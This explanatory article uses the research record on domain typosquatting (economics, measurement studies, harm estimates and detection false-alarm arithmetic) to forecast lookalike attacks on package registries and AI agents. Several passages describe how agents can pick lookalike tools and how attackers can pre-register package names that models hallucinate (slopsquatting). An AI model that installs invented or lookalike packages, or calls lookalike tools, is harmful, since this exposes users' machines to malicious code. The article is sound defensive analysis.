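# Typosquatting as a model for lookalike attacks on AI systems: what the domain-name record predicts about package names, agent tools and near-miss prompts

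## What is typosquatting, and how could it predict attacks on AI systems?

Typosquatting is the registration of a near-misspelling of a known name in order to catch people who meant the real one. It began with web addresses. A person who wants facebook.com and drops a letter may arrive at a stranger's site, and the stranger makes money from the visit. *The Long “Taile” of Typosquatting Domain Names* (Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues, 2014) defines typosquatting by two conditions: the registrant wants traffic intended for another address, and that address belongs to somebody else. This definition excludes a company that registers misspellings of its own name (a defensive registration) and a firm with unrelated business whose name happens to be one letter away from a famous one.

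People and machines now rely on names for more than visiting websites. Programmers install ready-made code by name, and AI systems that carry out tasks pick their tools by name. These AI systems also sometimes write names that nobody has registered. In each case, an attacker can prepare a lookalike and wait. We have more than 25 years of evidence from the web on who does this, how they make money from it and what reduces it, but the record for AI systems is much shorter. How well the web record predicts attacks on AI systems depends on how similar the underlying mechanisms are.

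### How a name becomes a destination

Computers on the internet find one another by number. For roughly the first decade of the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, the directory was a single file of host names, according to the National Academies. The domain name system later replaced it with a directory spread across many machines. When someone types a name, the browser asks this system for the matching number and connects to whatever machine answers there. Getting from a name to the specific thing fetched is called resolution, and it uses the name exactly as given. If the name is one letter off and somebody has registered that misspelling, the lookup succeeds just as it would have for the correct name.

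Domain names are easy to register. Moore and Edelman describe the process in *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting* (2010). The buyer applies to a registrar, such as GoDaddy, which asks the registry whether the name is free. The registry for .com is Verisign, and it works under the authority of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Each step involves a payment, but at the time of sale the registrar checks only whether the name is available, not whether the buyer has a right to it. At the end of June 2026, there were 401.6 million registered domain names, according to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026).

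People usually reach a wrong domain by mistyping a name, but they may also misremember it or follow a link in an email. A programmer's typo can also send them there. *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* (Spaulding, Upadhyaya and Mohaisen, 2016) describes an experiment in which Nikiforakis and colleagues registered a misspelling of googlesyndication.com, an address from which websites load code, and logged 163,188 unique visitors in 15 days. Someone who built a page they visited had misspelled the address, so every browser that opened the page contacted the wrong domain, even though the visitor had typed nothing wrong.

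Package registries work much like that second case. A package is a unit of reusable code, and a registry such as PyPI (for the language Python) or npm (for JavaScript) records which package each name points to. When a developer types a one-line command containing a name, the installer downloads the package with exactly that name, along with any packages it depends on, and may run some of the code immediately. A wrong name can come from a typing slip, a line copied from a tutorial, a project file that repeats the error on every machine that uses it, or an AI coding assistant's suggestion. Someone who lands on the wrong website can look at the page, but the installer shows only a few lines of progress before it finishes.

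The third path runs through an agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and fetching resources. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a calendar search. The surrounding software places a list of tools in the model's input, each with a name and a short description. When the user asks for something in ordinary words, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Many tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Others come with skills, which are downloadable folders of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability.

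An agent can end up with a wrong name in more ways. It may choose the wrong tool when two have similar names or descriptions. It may take a wrong address from a web page it has just read. Or the model may hallucinate, producing plausible text with no basis in fact, and write a package name that nobody has registered. Registering these hallucinated names in advance as an attack is called slopsquatting.

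### The family of lookalike names

Misspelling is one of several ways to make a name that people or machines take for another.

| Kind | What changes | Harmless example | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | A letter goes missing, doubles, swaps places or gives way to its neighbour on the keyboard | exmple.com for example.com | Fingers |
| Added word (combosquatting) | A plausible word joins a correctly spelled name | example-login.com | Judgement |
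| Homograph | A similar character from another alphabet replaces a letter | example.com with a Cyrillic "а" | Eyes |
| Sound-alike | A word gives way to another with the same sound | "ate" for "eight" | Ear or memory |
| Bit error | One binary digit flips in a computer's memory | mic2osoft.com for microsoft.com | Hardware |

The last column matters more for AI than the spelling does. A homograph is useless against someone who types the address, since hardly anybody types a Cyrillic letter into an English word by accident, so the attacker has to put a link in front of the victim. Visual resemblance can work very well once the link is there. Spaulding and colleagues cite a test in which 90.9 percent of participants accepted a copy of a bank's website at an address with two v's in place of a w. Yet their survey also reports a measurement study that found homograph attacks rare in practice.

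Squatting can also exploit errors made by machines, without any human mistake. In the code that computers use for text, "r" and "2" differ by a single binary digit, so a memory fault can turn one into the other. The security researcher Artem Dinaburg registered 30 domain names that such faults could produce and, over eight months, logged 52,317 requests from 12,949 internet addresses, though nobody had mistyped or misread a name. The squatter only has to be able to anticipate the error, and the errors of a language model that keeps inventing the same package name would be far easier to anticipate than a memory chip's.

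### From kaplan.com to joecarton.com

The first squatters registered correctly spelled names. In 1994, domain names were free and went to whoever asked first. In *Billions Registered*, a *Wired* article about companies that had not yet claimed their own addresses, Quittner (1994) wrote, "Right now, there are no rules". He registered mcdonalds.com himself. According to a Stanford website on the history of domain names, he would give it up only if McDonald's paid for a fast internet connection at a Brooklyn public school.

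The same year, according to its own company history, The Princeton Review bought kaplan.com, the name of its main rival in test preparation, and invited visitors to post complaints about Kaplan. It faced a lawsuit within four days and gave up the name in arbitration. Others took names for money. Dennis Toeppen registered hundreds, including aircanada.com and eddiebauer.com, and demanded large ransoms from the trademark holders, according to the Berkman Center's *Domain Name Caselaw*.

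This was cybersquatting, and it was limited by the number of correctly spelled names each company had. There are far more misspellings. The word "typosquatter" may date from a 1998 article by R. C. Cumbow in the *New York Law Journal*, according to Spaulding and colleagues, and large-scale registration followed within about a year. In *Large-Scale Registration of Domains with Typographical Errors* (2003), Edelman traced more than 8,800 names to John Zuccarini and his various business names. Fifteen were registered before August 1999, and nearly all the rest between then and March 2002.

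*Shields v. Zuccarini* (Aldisert, 2001), the appeal judgment against Zuccarini, describes how a few of them worked. In November 1999 he registered joecarton.com and four other variations on joecartoon.com, the site of a graphic artist named Joseph Shields. Advertisers paid him between ten and twenty-five cents for every click. He told the court that the frequency of typing errors had astonished him. Unlike Toeppen, who needed a company willing to pay a ransom, Zuccarini could make money from careless visitors without the owner of the real name ever getting in touch.

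The Princeton Review later became a target of typosquatting. In 2003 it brought a complaint over a misspelling of its own web address, recorded in WIPO's *The Princeton Review v. RaveClub Berlin*. RaveClub Berlin was one of the names under which Zuccarini did business.

### The squatter's arithmetic

Zuccarini's profits rose with the traffic to his sites, so he needed more names, and names that people were likely to visit by mistake. That is the explanation in the Berkman Center's *Domain Name Typosquatter Still Generating Millions*, and a short formula makes it precise enough to test. The formula is a device made for the comparison between domains and AI systems. It does not come from the research literature. The expected profit from one lookalike name over a year is

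N × p × q × v − c

where

- N is the number of requests that people or machines make for the real name in that year;
- p is the share of those requests that land on the lookalike instead;
- q is the share of landings that pay, for instance because the visitor clicks an advertisement or types in a password;
- v is the value to the squatter of each paying landing;
- c is the cost of registering the name and of being removed, which includes the fee, the work, and any penalty weighted by its likelihood.

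Suppose a site receives 10 million visits a year and one visit in 10,000 goes to a particular misspelling. The squatter who owns that misspelling gets 1,000 visits. If one in five visitors clicks an advertisement and each click pays 25 cents, the squatter earns $50 a year, or $40 after paying $10 for the name. These numbers are invented, but the $10 cost is close to a real price. Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026) reports that the standard wholesale fee for a .com name has been $10.97 a year since November 2026.

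If a site had a tenth of the traffic, its misspelling would earn $5 and cost $10, so it wouldn't be worth registering. The misspelling breaks even when the site gets c ÷ (p × q × v) visits a year, which is 2 million here. If the cost fell to $1, the threshold would fall to 200,000.

Raising v has the same effect. If a name still costs $10, a squatter who steals passwords worth $100 each, and succeeds with one landing in ten, breaks even at 10,000 visits a year to the real site. The higher value of a landing is the main reason to expect trouble when the method moves from advertising to code, where a landing can give the squatter access to a company's servers.

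The symbols mean slightly different things in the new settings. For packages, N is the number of intended installations, and q is the share that reach a machine with something worth taking. For agent tools, N is the number of tasks that call for the real tool, and p is the share in which the agent picks the lookalike. Hallucinated names fit less easily because there is no real name to request. For them, N is the number of requests on which a model might invent the name, and p is the share in which it does so and the installation goes ahead.

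### What the formula predicts

Squatters should target popular and lucrative names most, because N and v multiply everything else. Moore and Edelman found both patterns. They estimated that 2,537 misspellings of google.com were in use as .com addresses, compared with an average of 281 for the 3,264 popular sites they studied. After adjusting for popularity, the average shopping site attracted 143 more than the average science site, and squatters registered more names in categories where advertisers paid more per click. Spelling difficulty, measured by double letters and by pairs of i and e, made no difference, so p seems to have varied too little among well-known sites to matter. This may not hold for language models, since they could make errors much more often on some names than on others.

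When registration is cheap, squatting should spread to minor names, as the example with the $1 fee suggests. Szurdi and colleagues looked for possible misspellings of about 488,000 .com sites and found that only 6.8 percent of these misspellings targeted the 10,000 most popular sites, which is compatible with the first prediction. Minor sites drew most of the possible misspellings because there are far more of them. The top 10,000 made up about 2 percent of the sites, so each still attracted roughly three times as many as a minor site.

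A few operators should hold most of the names. This prediction adds an assumption to the formula for a single name, which is that some costs arise only once, such as writing the software that generates misspellings or arranging a contract with an advertising network. Someone with 10,000 names can spread those costs across all of them. Moore and Edelman found that 63 percent of the misspelled domains with Google advertisements used one of five account codes. That figure probably overstates the concentration of ownership, because some of the large accounts belonged to companies that pool traffic from many smaller holders. If the fixed costs fall because anyone can have the software written in an afternoon, there is less reason to expect concentration.

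Removing names one case at a time is unlikely to end typosquatting. If a squatter has 1,000 names that each earn $40 a year, losing ten of them to trademark owners removes only $400 of $40,000 in annual income, and replacements cost $10 each. Edelman judged the arbitration procedure for domain disputes effective against the names it targeted, but at a cost of several thousand dollars each. A court order against an individual squatter did not solve the problem either. Eight months after a court permanently barred Zuccarini from registering misspellings, he still held more than five thousand names.

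Squatting should shrink when an intermediary cuts off revenue or reach. An advertising network that stops paying for misspelled domains sets v to zero for every squatter who depends on it, and a registry that blocks lookalikes sets p to zero. Moore and Edelman argued this in 2010 but had not yet shown it. They called advertising platforms the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that could prevent the harm with the least effort, and knew of none that had adopted the measures they proposed.

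The closest thing to a test at the time involved domain tasting, a related abuse in which speculators registered names in bulk and used a five-day refund period to avoid paying for them. ICANN changed the refund policy in 2009 and tasting almost disappeared, as Szurdi and colleagues report, but typosquatting continued. A central rule change can evidently end a practice whose profit depends on that rule, while a related practice with ordinary fees and better margins survives.

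### What has to be in place

These predictions should hold only where registration is cheap and first-come, and where the namespace is shared, meaning that a given name points to the same thing for everyone who uses it. If each company kept its own private list of approved tools, a squatter would have to get onto the lists one by one, and N would shrink to the traffic of a single company. A registry that examined every applicant's claim to a name would raise c and reject many lookalikes before they earned anything.

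Finally, the errors have to be predictable and recur. A squatter who owns one name would catch at most one of a thousand users who each made a different mistake. Human typing errors meet this condition well. According to Spaulding and colleagues, about 99 percent of the squatted names that Banerjee and colleagues identified in 2008 were one character away from their targets. Whether the same wrong name recurs in language models across users, rewordings of a request, and different models is an empirical question.

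Public package registries such as PyPI and npm meet the first two conditions about as fully as the web does. Agent tools meet them when the agent draws on an open directory. The odd case is the near-miss prompt, an input that differs from another by a few characters or words and that a system either treats differently or wrongly treats as the same. An attacker can search for such a prompt and reuse it once found, but can't buy it from a registry, and it has no owner who could take it away.

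## How did domain typosquatting make money, and how much harm did it do?

Typosquatters made most of their money by showing advertisements to people who had mistyped an address. Each visit earned very little, and the typical visitor lost a few seconds. Malware and stolen messages make up a small part of the record. This matters for forecasting attacks on AI systems, because far more people reach a lookalike than are harmed by it.

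### An advertising business

Moore and Edelman gave the fullest account of the typosquatting business. They started with the 3,264 .com names of at least five characters among the 6,000 most popular websites in June 2009. For each name, they listed every string within two typing errors (adding, dropping or replacing a character, or swapping two neighbouring ones). Of these strings, 1,910,738 were among the roughly 81 million .com names then registered. Many were unrelated to the popular sites, since two changes can turn one ordinary name into another, so the researchers checked 2,195 by hand and scaled down the total using the share of each kind that were real misspellings. They estimated that there were about 938,000 typo domains, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 711,000 to 1.24 million.

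To find out what the domains were used for, they sent a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, to the 284,914 most likely ones. It could classify only about 93,000, because nearly 195,000 blocked it or had pages it could not interpret. Of the classified domains, 79 percent showed pay-per-click advertisements, which advertisers pay for each time a visitor clicks. The often-quoted figure of 80 percent therefore applies to about a third of the domains visited. It may well hold for the rest, because two thirds of the unclassified domains shared an internet address and a name server (the machine that answers lookups for a domain) with domains where the crawler had seen such advertisements.

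Most of these were parked domains, meaning registered names with no real site behind them. The owner needs no product and writes no content. An advertising network chooses the advertisements, counts the clicks, collects the money and gives the owner a share. Google was the advertising network on at least 53,364 of the domains and Yahoo on 19,145.

The company whose name the visitor had misspelled was often paying for the advertisements. On one misspelling of expedia.com, the top link was an advertisement for Expedia, with its competitors Orbitz and CheapTickets underneath. Expedia was paying Google for a customer who had already tried to visit its site. If it had refused to advertise on parked domains, the page would have shown only its competitors. Moore and Edelman found such self-advertising for 263 popular sites, on 36 percent of those sites' typo domains.

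The remaining fifth of the classified domains sent visitors somewhere else. Of these, 4,133 shared name servers with the real site, so they were probably defensive registrations. Another 4,879 led to just 75 competing websites. One little-known file-sharing site drew visitors from 128 misspellings of its better-known rivals. Other squatters used affiliate marketing, in which a shop pays a commission to partners who send it customers. A squatter who joins such a programme can forward people to the shop they wanted without their noticing. The shop bears the whole cost, because it pays the squatter a commission on purchases those people were going to make anyway.

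Moore and Edelman compared 15 categories of website and found that squatters favoured those with high advertising prices. They estimated how many extra typo domains each category attracted after allowing for the popularity of its sites, then compared this with Google's price estimates for the category's ten most frequent keywords. They concluded that high advertising prices spur registrations. That is plausible, but data on 15 categories at one point in time can't rule out that visitors interested in, say, shopping are also worth more to competitors and affiliates, which could attract squatters too. Under either explanation, squatters registered more typo domains in categories where visits were worth more.

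The 63 percent share held by the five largest advertising accounts covers only the 39,238 domains on which the crawler could read an account code, or 74 percent of the domains with Google advertisements. Even if none of the other domains belonged to those accounts, they would still have 46 percent of all domains with Google advertisements.

Moore and Edelman disclosed that Edelman was co-counsel in a lawsuit against Google over advertising on typo domains. Their counts don't depend on his role in the lawsuit. Their statement that payments from advertising platforms are the "sole force" behind most typosquatting is an argument as well as a finding, and it is stronger than a correlation can support.

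The revenue from typosquatting is known only roughly. Moore and Edelman estimated that misspellings of the top 100,000 websites drew at least 68.2 million visitors a day, according to *Measuring Typosquatting Perpetrators and Funders*, their summary of their own work on Light Blue Touchpaper. ITPro's *URL typing errors earning Google $500 million a year?* put Google's income from these sites at perhaps $500 million a year, or about two cents per visitor. Moore and Edelman called their revenue calculation a back-of-the-envelope estimate because Google published no revenue figures for this part of its business.

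### Why the counts disagree

Later researchers studied less famous sites, changes over time and other kinds of lookalikes. Their totals range from thousands to millions, mainly because they counted different things.

Szurdi and colleagues searched the .com names registered in March 2013 for those one typing error away from 488,000 target sites, and found 4.7 million candidates. They inspected 4,000 names by hand. Most candidates resembling the top 10,000 sites were real typo domains, and the share fell to around half for less popular sites. Projecting this to all of .com, they estimated that 21.2 million names, a fifth of those registered, were typo domains.

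The 21.2 million "true typo domains" include defensive registrations and parked pages without advertisements, neither of which the researchers counted as typosquatting.

A registration does not prove a profit either. People re-registered 49.5 percent of misspelled names that lapsed, compared with 28.5 percent for a random sample of .com names. Szurdi and colleagues suspect that newcomers can see others squatting but can't see what they earn, so even an unprofitable practice keeps attracting people. If so, the number of registrations partly reflects what squatters hope to earn.

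*Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) covered far fewer sites but tracked them more closely. Every day from April to October 2013, the researchers' software visited possible misspellings of the 500 most popular websites' domain names. It covered five errors: a missing dot after "www", a dropped letter, a doubled letter, two swapped letters, and a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. These errors produced 28,179 names, of which 17,172 led to a web page at some point. The researchers labelled 13,526 names malicious on at least one day, and about 10,500 on an average day.

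Here "malicious" covers any page set up to profit from a mistake, including parked pages and pages that offer the name for sale. Parked pages with advertisements made up 51 percent of all pages visited and about three quarters of the malicious ones. Scam pages, which ask for personal details or offer malware to download, made up 2.4 percent of all pages.

The daily visits also showed that some malicious domains changed the kind of page they served, which a single crawl would have missed. About 65 percent showed the same kind throughout, but some switched as many as 79 times. One misspelling of youtube.com rotated between advertisements, affiliate redirects and scams from one visit to the next.

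Infrastructure was concentrated here as well, with four networks, three of them owned by parking companies, serving half of the malicious domains. Agten and colleagues also estimated what a domain earned by comparing prices. A name ending in .com.br cost about $43 a year and one ending in .jp about $107, while the other endings they compared cost less than $15. Squatters had taken a much smaller share of the possible misspellings under .jp than under .br, so the researchers inferred that a misspelling of a popular site earned between $43 and $107 a year. Two countries are weak evidence, and the true figure may be higher, because squatters who can still find cheap names have no reason to buy expensive ones. Even $43 a year would have covered the price of a .com name several times over.

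The most recent census is *Squatspotting* (2025), by Wung, Kranig and colleagues, which used data from September 2024. They started with 721 of the 1,000 most popular domains, leaving out very short names. They then looked for eight kinds of lookalike, including one or two typing errors, added words, sound-alikes, changed endings such as .org for .com, and combinations of these. They found 2,305,556 lookalikes that resolved to an internet address. Almost half combined a typing error with a changed ending, and only 46,511 were a single typing error away from the target with the ending intact.

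For most of the 2.3 million names, nobody knows the owner's purpose. Some 48 percent returned no web page and gave no other clue, and another 16 percent pointed to private addresses that the public internet cannot reach. About 24 percent were parked, and 10 percent belonged to legitimate sites with similar names. The census may include names that nobody has registered. More than 83,000 of the names that returned no page used name servers at nic.vg and lanic.net.la, which belong to the registries of the British Virgin Islands and Laos, and no name on those servers returned a page. A registry that answers lookups for every possible name under its ending, registered or not, would produce the same pattern. Wung and colleagues think it more likely that most of the names that returned no page are registered but not yet in use.

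| Source | Sites imitated | What counts as a lookalike | Data from | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Edelman | 3,264 popular .com sites | Up to two typing errors, .com only | 2009 | 938,000 | Misspellings put to any use |
| Szurdi and colleagues | 488,000 .com sites, projected to all of .com | One typing error, .com only | 2013 | 21.2 million | Also defensive registrations and parked pages without advertisements |
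| Agten and colleagues | 500 most popular sites | Five kinds of single typing error | 2013 | 13,526 | Names that profited from mistakes on at least one day |
| Wung and colleagues | 721 popular sites | Eight methods, including added words and changed endings | 2024 | 2.3 million | Every lookalike that resolves, including unrelated businesses |

These totals rise and then fall over time only because the counting rules changed. The 2.3 million names amount to about 3,200 per target site, but only 65 per site if we count just single typing errors with the same domain ending. Earlier studies also differed in their target sites, the number of misspellings they generated and the share in use, so Spaulding and colleagues had to list all three for each study. The proportions are easier to compare than the totals, and in each case parked pages far outnumber pages that attack the visitor.

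### Malware was the exception

To test the common security warning that typosquatters spread malware, Szurdi and colleagues compared their domains with 12 blacklists of dangerous sites. On every list, popular sites were more likely to appear than their misspellings. Google's Safe Browsing service, for instance, had flagged 1.9 percent of the popular .com sites for malware but only 0.16 percent of the true typo domains. Phishing, which uses fake pages to steal passwords, was about equally rare in both groups, at roughly one domain in 20,000.

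Eleven years later, Wung and colleagues classed about 0.25% of the lookalike domains they studied as malicious. Most of these were set up to trick visitors into giving up information, and names with an added word were the most common kind. People rarely type an extra word by accident, so this makes sense if password thieves mostly send out links, as homograph attackers have to.

Blacklists miss some malicious sites because they contain only what somebody has noticed, and people notice trouble on popular sites sooner. Some squatters also hide from researchers. Agten and colleagues found domains that showed their crawler a blank page but displayed content when the researchers connected through another country. The true rate of malicious pages could therefore be several times the measured rate. But even if it were ten times the measured rate in the 2024 data, malicious names would make up about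 2.5 percent of the total, compared with 24 percent for parked names.

### What a wrong turn costs

In *Every Second Counts* (2015), Khan, Huo and colleagues developed a method called intent inference to measure typosquatting's effect on users, which page counts don't capture well. The method works because people who notice a typing error usually go on to the site they wanted. The researchers searched records from a large American university's network for pairs of names that differed by one typing error and that the same user had probably requested within 33 seconds. They treated the first name as a typo for the second if at least 20 percent of requests for the first led to a request for the second.

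The addresses nhl.com and nfl.com differ by one letter, but only 0.08 percent of requests for nhl.com led to nfl.com, so people who visit the hockey league's site evidently mean to. By contrast, 90 percent of requests for eba.com led to ebay.com, although the site at eba.com appeared to have no connection with eBay. This method shows which site visitors wanted, but not whether the owner of the similar address intended to catch them.

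In the same records, about 15 percent of the mistyped visits were meant for sites outside the million most popular. This helps answer a question that Szurdi and colleagues had left open, whether misspellings of obscure sites get any visitors.

The university also logged failed lookups, so Khan and colleagues could compare squatters' pages with the error page a browser shows when nobody owns the misspelled name. They also looked at misspellings that the real site's owner had registered, most of which forwarded visitors automatically.

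| What the mistyped address led to | Average delay before reaching the right site | Visits that did not continue to the right site |
|---|---|---|
| A domain run by the real site's owner | 2.87 seconds | 3.3% |
| A squatter's page | 9.58 seconds | 16.8% |
| An error page | 10.38 seconds | 11.5% |

Compared with an error page, then, squatting lost the real sites about 5 percent of their mistyped visits. The effect on users' time is less clear because the paper's figures conflict. Its abstract gives a loss of 1.3 seconds per event relative to an error page, and Zhou Li, one of the researchers, repeated that figure in CircleID's *Harm Caused by Typosquatting Is Still Modest Research Suggests* (2015). But the averages in the table imply a saving of 0.8 seconds, as does the paper's total, which is a saving of almost nine hours over some 40,000 visits to squatters' pages. The averages are the better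 guide because the total follows from them. Either way, the difference is about a second per event.

Typosquatting wastes 262 person-years of American users' time annually, worth about $38 million, compared with a world where every real owner registers the misspellings and forwards visitors. But it saves 31 person-years if users would otherwise reach an error page.

Khan and colleagues used typical advertising prices to value the visits that sites lost to typosquatters. They estimated that for every 1,000 mistyped visits that reached a squatter, the real site lost $48.58 and the squatter gained $2.70, a ratio of 18 to 1. They cite an estimated ratio of 100 to 1 for spam. The researchers warned that these numbers rest on many rough assumptions, but the numbers suggest that a squatter's income understates the damage to the site.

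The method is most likely to miss the sites that would do the most harm, because it relies on visitors noticing and correcting their typos. The researchers counted an address as a typo only if at least 20 percent of its visitors went on to the real site, so they would have missed a fake bank page that fooled more than 80 percent. They also left malware and stolen passwords out of their measure of harm because earlier work had found very little of either. Their results describe the ordinary nuisance of typosquatting and cannot rule out rare but serious losses.

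### Misdirected email

Email typosquatting seems more dangerous because the sender, unlike someone who lands on the wrong web page, may never notice the mistake, and the message may contain anything. To test this, Szurdi and Christin (2017), in *Email Typosquatting*, registered 76 misspelled domains, most of them imitating email and internet providers, and collected the email that arrived over seven months. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and their software removed sensitive details such as card numbers and encrypted the rest.

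At the rate the researchers observed, the domains would receive almost 119 million emails a year. Nearly all of these would be spam, and about 6,000, or roughly one in 20,000, would be genuine mail sent to a mistyped address. The researchers read 103 messages, which included visa documents, medical records and CVs. Of the 27 domains that imitated ordinary email providers, two received most of the genuine messages and 12 received 99 percent.

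Szurdi and Christin then estimated how much email was reaching other people's typo domains. They fitted a statistical model to 25 of their own domains, using the popularity of the real provider, how visible the error was, and whether the wrong key was next to the right one. Applied to 1,211 misspellings of five large providers, the model predicted 260,514 emails a year. They raised this to 846,219 because people drop and swap letters more often than they make the errors covered by the 25 domains. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 58,460 to about 4 million. At the central estimate, a squatter would pay less than two cents in registration fees per email.

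In a second experiment, the researchers posed as victims and sent harmless test messages to 50,995 typo domains, 7,269 of which accepted mail. They then sent each of those domains four messages containing bait: a password for an email account, a password for a server, a link to a tax document, and a file with payment details. Someone appeared to read 15 of the about 29,000 messages, and two led somebody to use the bait. Someone in Caracas looked at the tax document for 28 seconds, and someone in Poland tried to log in to the server.

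Szurdi and Christin probably undercounted the readers. They detected them through a tiny image that many mail programs do not load, and the message that led to the login attempt never registered as opened. Use of the bait was easier to detect, but they monitored the server for only about two weeks and the other bait for three months. Some squatters may also have become suspicious, since a person who owned several of the domains could have received the same message more than once. Because of these flaws, the study could have missed a few thieves, but it is very unlikely to have missed theft on a large scale.

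### Exposure and exploitation

In the second experiment, people used the bait in two of about 29,000 messages. At that rate, 846,219 misdirected emails would lead to about 58 attempts at misuse, whereas a forecaster who saw only the first experiment might have predicted hundreds of thousands of privacy breaches a year. The figure of 58 is not a forecast, because the two experiments covered different domains and few ordinary emails contain a password. In the formula for a squatter's profit, N × p × q × v − c, exposure is N × p, and q is the share of landings that pay. Leaving out q here would inflate the estimate by a factor of more than ten thousand.

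Szurdi and Christin offer several explanations for the gap. Stealing from an email account carries a greater risk of punishment than showing advertisements. Some owners may not know that their domains accept mail, because the parking company's servers do so by default. Stealing email also takes more work than showing advertisements on a parked page, which earns money without any attention from the owner. An email thief has to find the few useful messages among large amounts of spam and then commit a second crime to profit from them.

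If email thieves held back because exploiting misdirected mail took too much work, the low rate of misuse in 2017 may not last. A language model can now sort through a mailbox for very little money, which raises the expected profit from the same mail even if people make no more typing errors than before. The number of exposed emails could then become a reasonable guide to losses, which it was not when sorting cost more.

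A forecast for lookalikes aimed at AI systems therefore has to include what happens after the wrong name resolves. A malicious package can run its code during installation, so it can do harm without the attacker having to read or sort anything. For such packages, exposure should predict harm much better than it did for email. A package name invented by a language model carries no such risk while it is unregistered, because the installer reports an error however often the model repeats the name.

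## How are lookalike names detected, and why do false alarms set the limit?

To catch lookalikes early, a defender has to find them among millions of harmless names. Defenders start with a list of names worth protecting, usually the most popular ones. A program generates every string that a typing error could produce from each name and checks which are registered. It then scores how closely each match resembles the protected name. Finally, a person or another program judges whether the registrant intends to deceive. Package registries often work in reverse, comparing each new name with a list of popular ones.

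Every step before the last is mechanical and needs little computation. The last step, judging intent, is hard because a name is weak evidence of what its owner wants. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of catplotlib, which is one letter away from matplotlib, a popular Python package for drawing charts. The name is an obvious joke, but a program that only counts differing letters would treat it like an attack.

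### Counting edits

Detectors usually score the similarity of two names by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements. Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two neighbouring characters as one change instead of two.

Suppose a developer who wants the Python package requests types "reqeusts" instead.

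| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | r | e | q | u | e | s | t | s |
| Typed | r | e | q | e | u | s | t | s |

The strings differ at positions 4 and 5. Swapping the two letters fixes both positions, so the Damerau-Levenshtein distance is 1. Levenshtein distance doesn't allow swaps, so the e and the u must each be replaced, which makes the distance 2. One Levenshtein edit can't be enough, because inserting or deleting a letter would change the length, and replacing one letter would leave the other position wrong.

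A detector that flags only names at distance one would therefore catch this typo under only one of the two definitions. Swaps are common, so the choice of definition matters. Moore and Edelman used the Damerau-Levenshtein version and cited Damerau's finding that a single insertion, deletion, replacement or swap causes 80 percent of spelling errors.

They also devised fat-finger distance, which counts the same four kinds of change but only when they involve neighbouring keys on a QWERTY keyboard. "Facebojk" is at fat-finger distance one from "facebook" because j is next to k. A q in the same place would also be one ordinary edit, but a finger is much less likely to slip that far.

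### How much a match reveals

The number of possible variants grows quickly with edit distance. Using only the 26 letters, 441 strings are one Damerau-Levenshtein edit away from `requests`, and close to 100,000 are two edits away. Many of the registered variants will be ordinary names unrelated to the original.

Moore and Edelman checked 2,195 domains by hand, using popular names of 5 to 15 characters and candidates at distances one and two on both the ordinary and the keyboard ("fat-finger") measure. At distance one, the overwhelming majority were real typo domains, whatever the length of the name. At distance two, false matches were more common, especially for short names. Candidates at fat-finger distance two were more often real typo domains than those at ordinary distance two, presumably because letters from neighbouring keys are better evidence of a slip than arbitrary letter changes.

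Their estimates for individual sites show how much the length of a name matters. About 44 percent of the 5,731 candidates for google.com were real typo domains, as were 42 percent of the 4,465 for hotels.com. For freecreditreport.com, they counted all 1,904 candidates as real. That figure is an extrapolation, since the name has 16 letters and the hand-checked sample stopped at 15, but few people would register a domain within two letters of such a long name by coincidence.

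Short names have closer neighbours because there are fewer short strings. Only about 12 million five-letter strings exist, and company names, surnames and abbreviations all draw on them. Moore and Edelman therefore left out names of four characters or fewer. When choosing which domains to crawl, they accepted candidates at distance two only if the popular name had at least ten characters.

Package registries are now crowded too. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, counted about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. He compared them with 104 package names that five language models had all invented. Of the 104, 54 were one edit away from a registered package and 81 were within two edits. Nobody had chosen these names to imitate anything, yet a detector with a two-edit threshold would have matched 78 percent of them to a real package. Churilov used that threshold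 in earlier versions of his paper but dropped it because it "says little".

One remedy is to compare new names only with popular packages. This reduces accidental matches, but the detector then misses imitations of less popular packages.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

A detector that is rarely wrong about a name can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a registry holds a million names, 1,000 of them malicious. A detector catches 95 percent of the malicious names and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

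| | Names | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9 percent, are right. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

The share of alarms that are right is called precision, and the share of malicious names that the detector catches is called recall. If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless names that the detector flags) and b the base rate (the share of all names that are malicious), then

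precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, better recall hardly raises precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 malicious names would have a precision of only 9.1 percent if it still flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise precision to 49 percent. False alarms therefore limit how widely a registry can use a detector. For the same reason, a test with equal numbers of good and bad packages can make a detector look far better than it will be in use.

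A base rate of one in a thousand is realistic. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, with the detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Each day the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so about 55 percent of its alarms were right. Over the whole trial it found about 92 malicious packages, or one in a thousand, although any attacks it missed would raise the true rate.

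The same trial shows that a much higher rate can be acceptable when there are fewer packages to check. A large software company used the detector to watch the 1,596 packages it had adopted. Even at a setting of 10 percent, its security team had only 1.24 false alarms a day to review. A company can therefore use a more sensitive setting for its own dependencies than PyPI can for everything that strangers upload.

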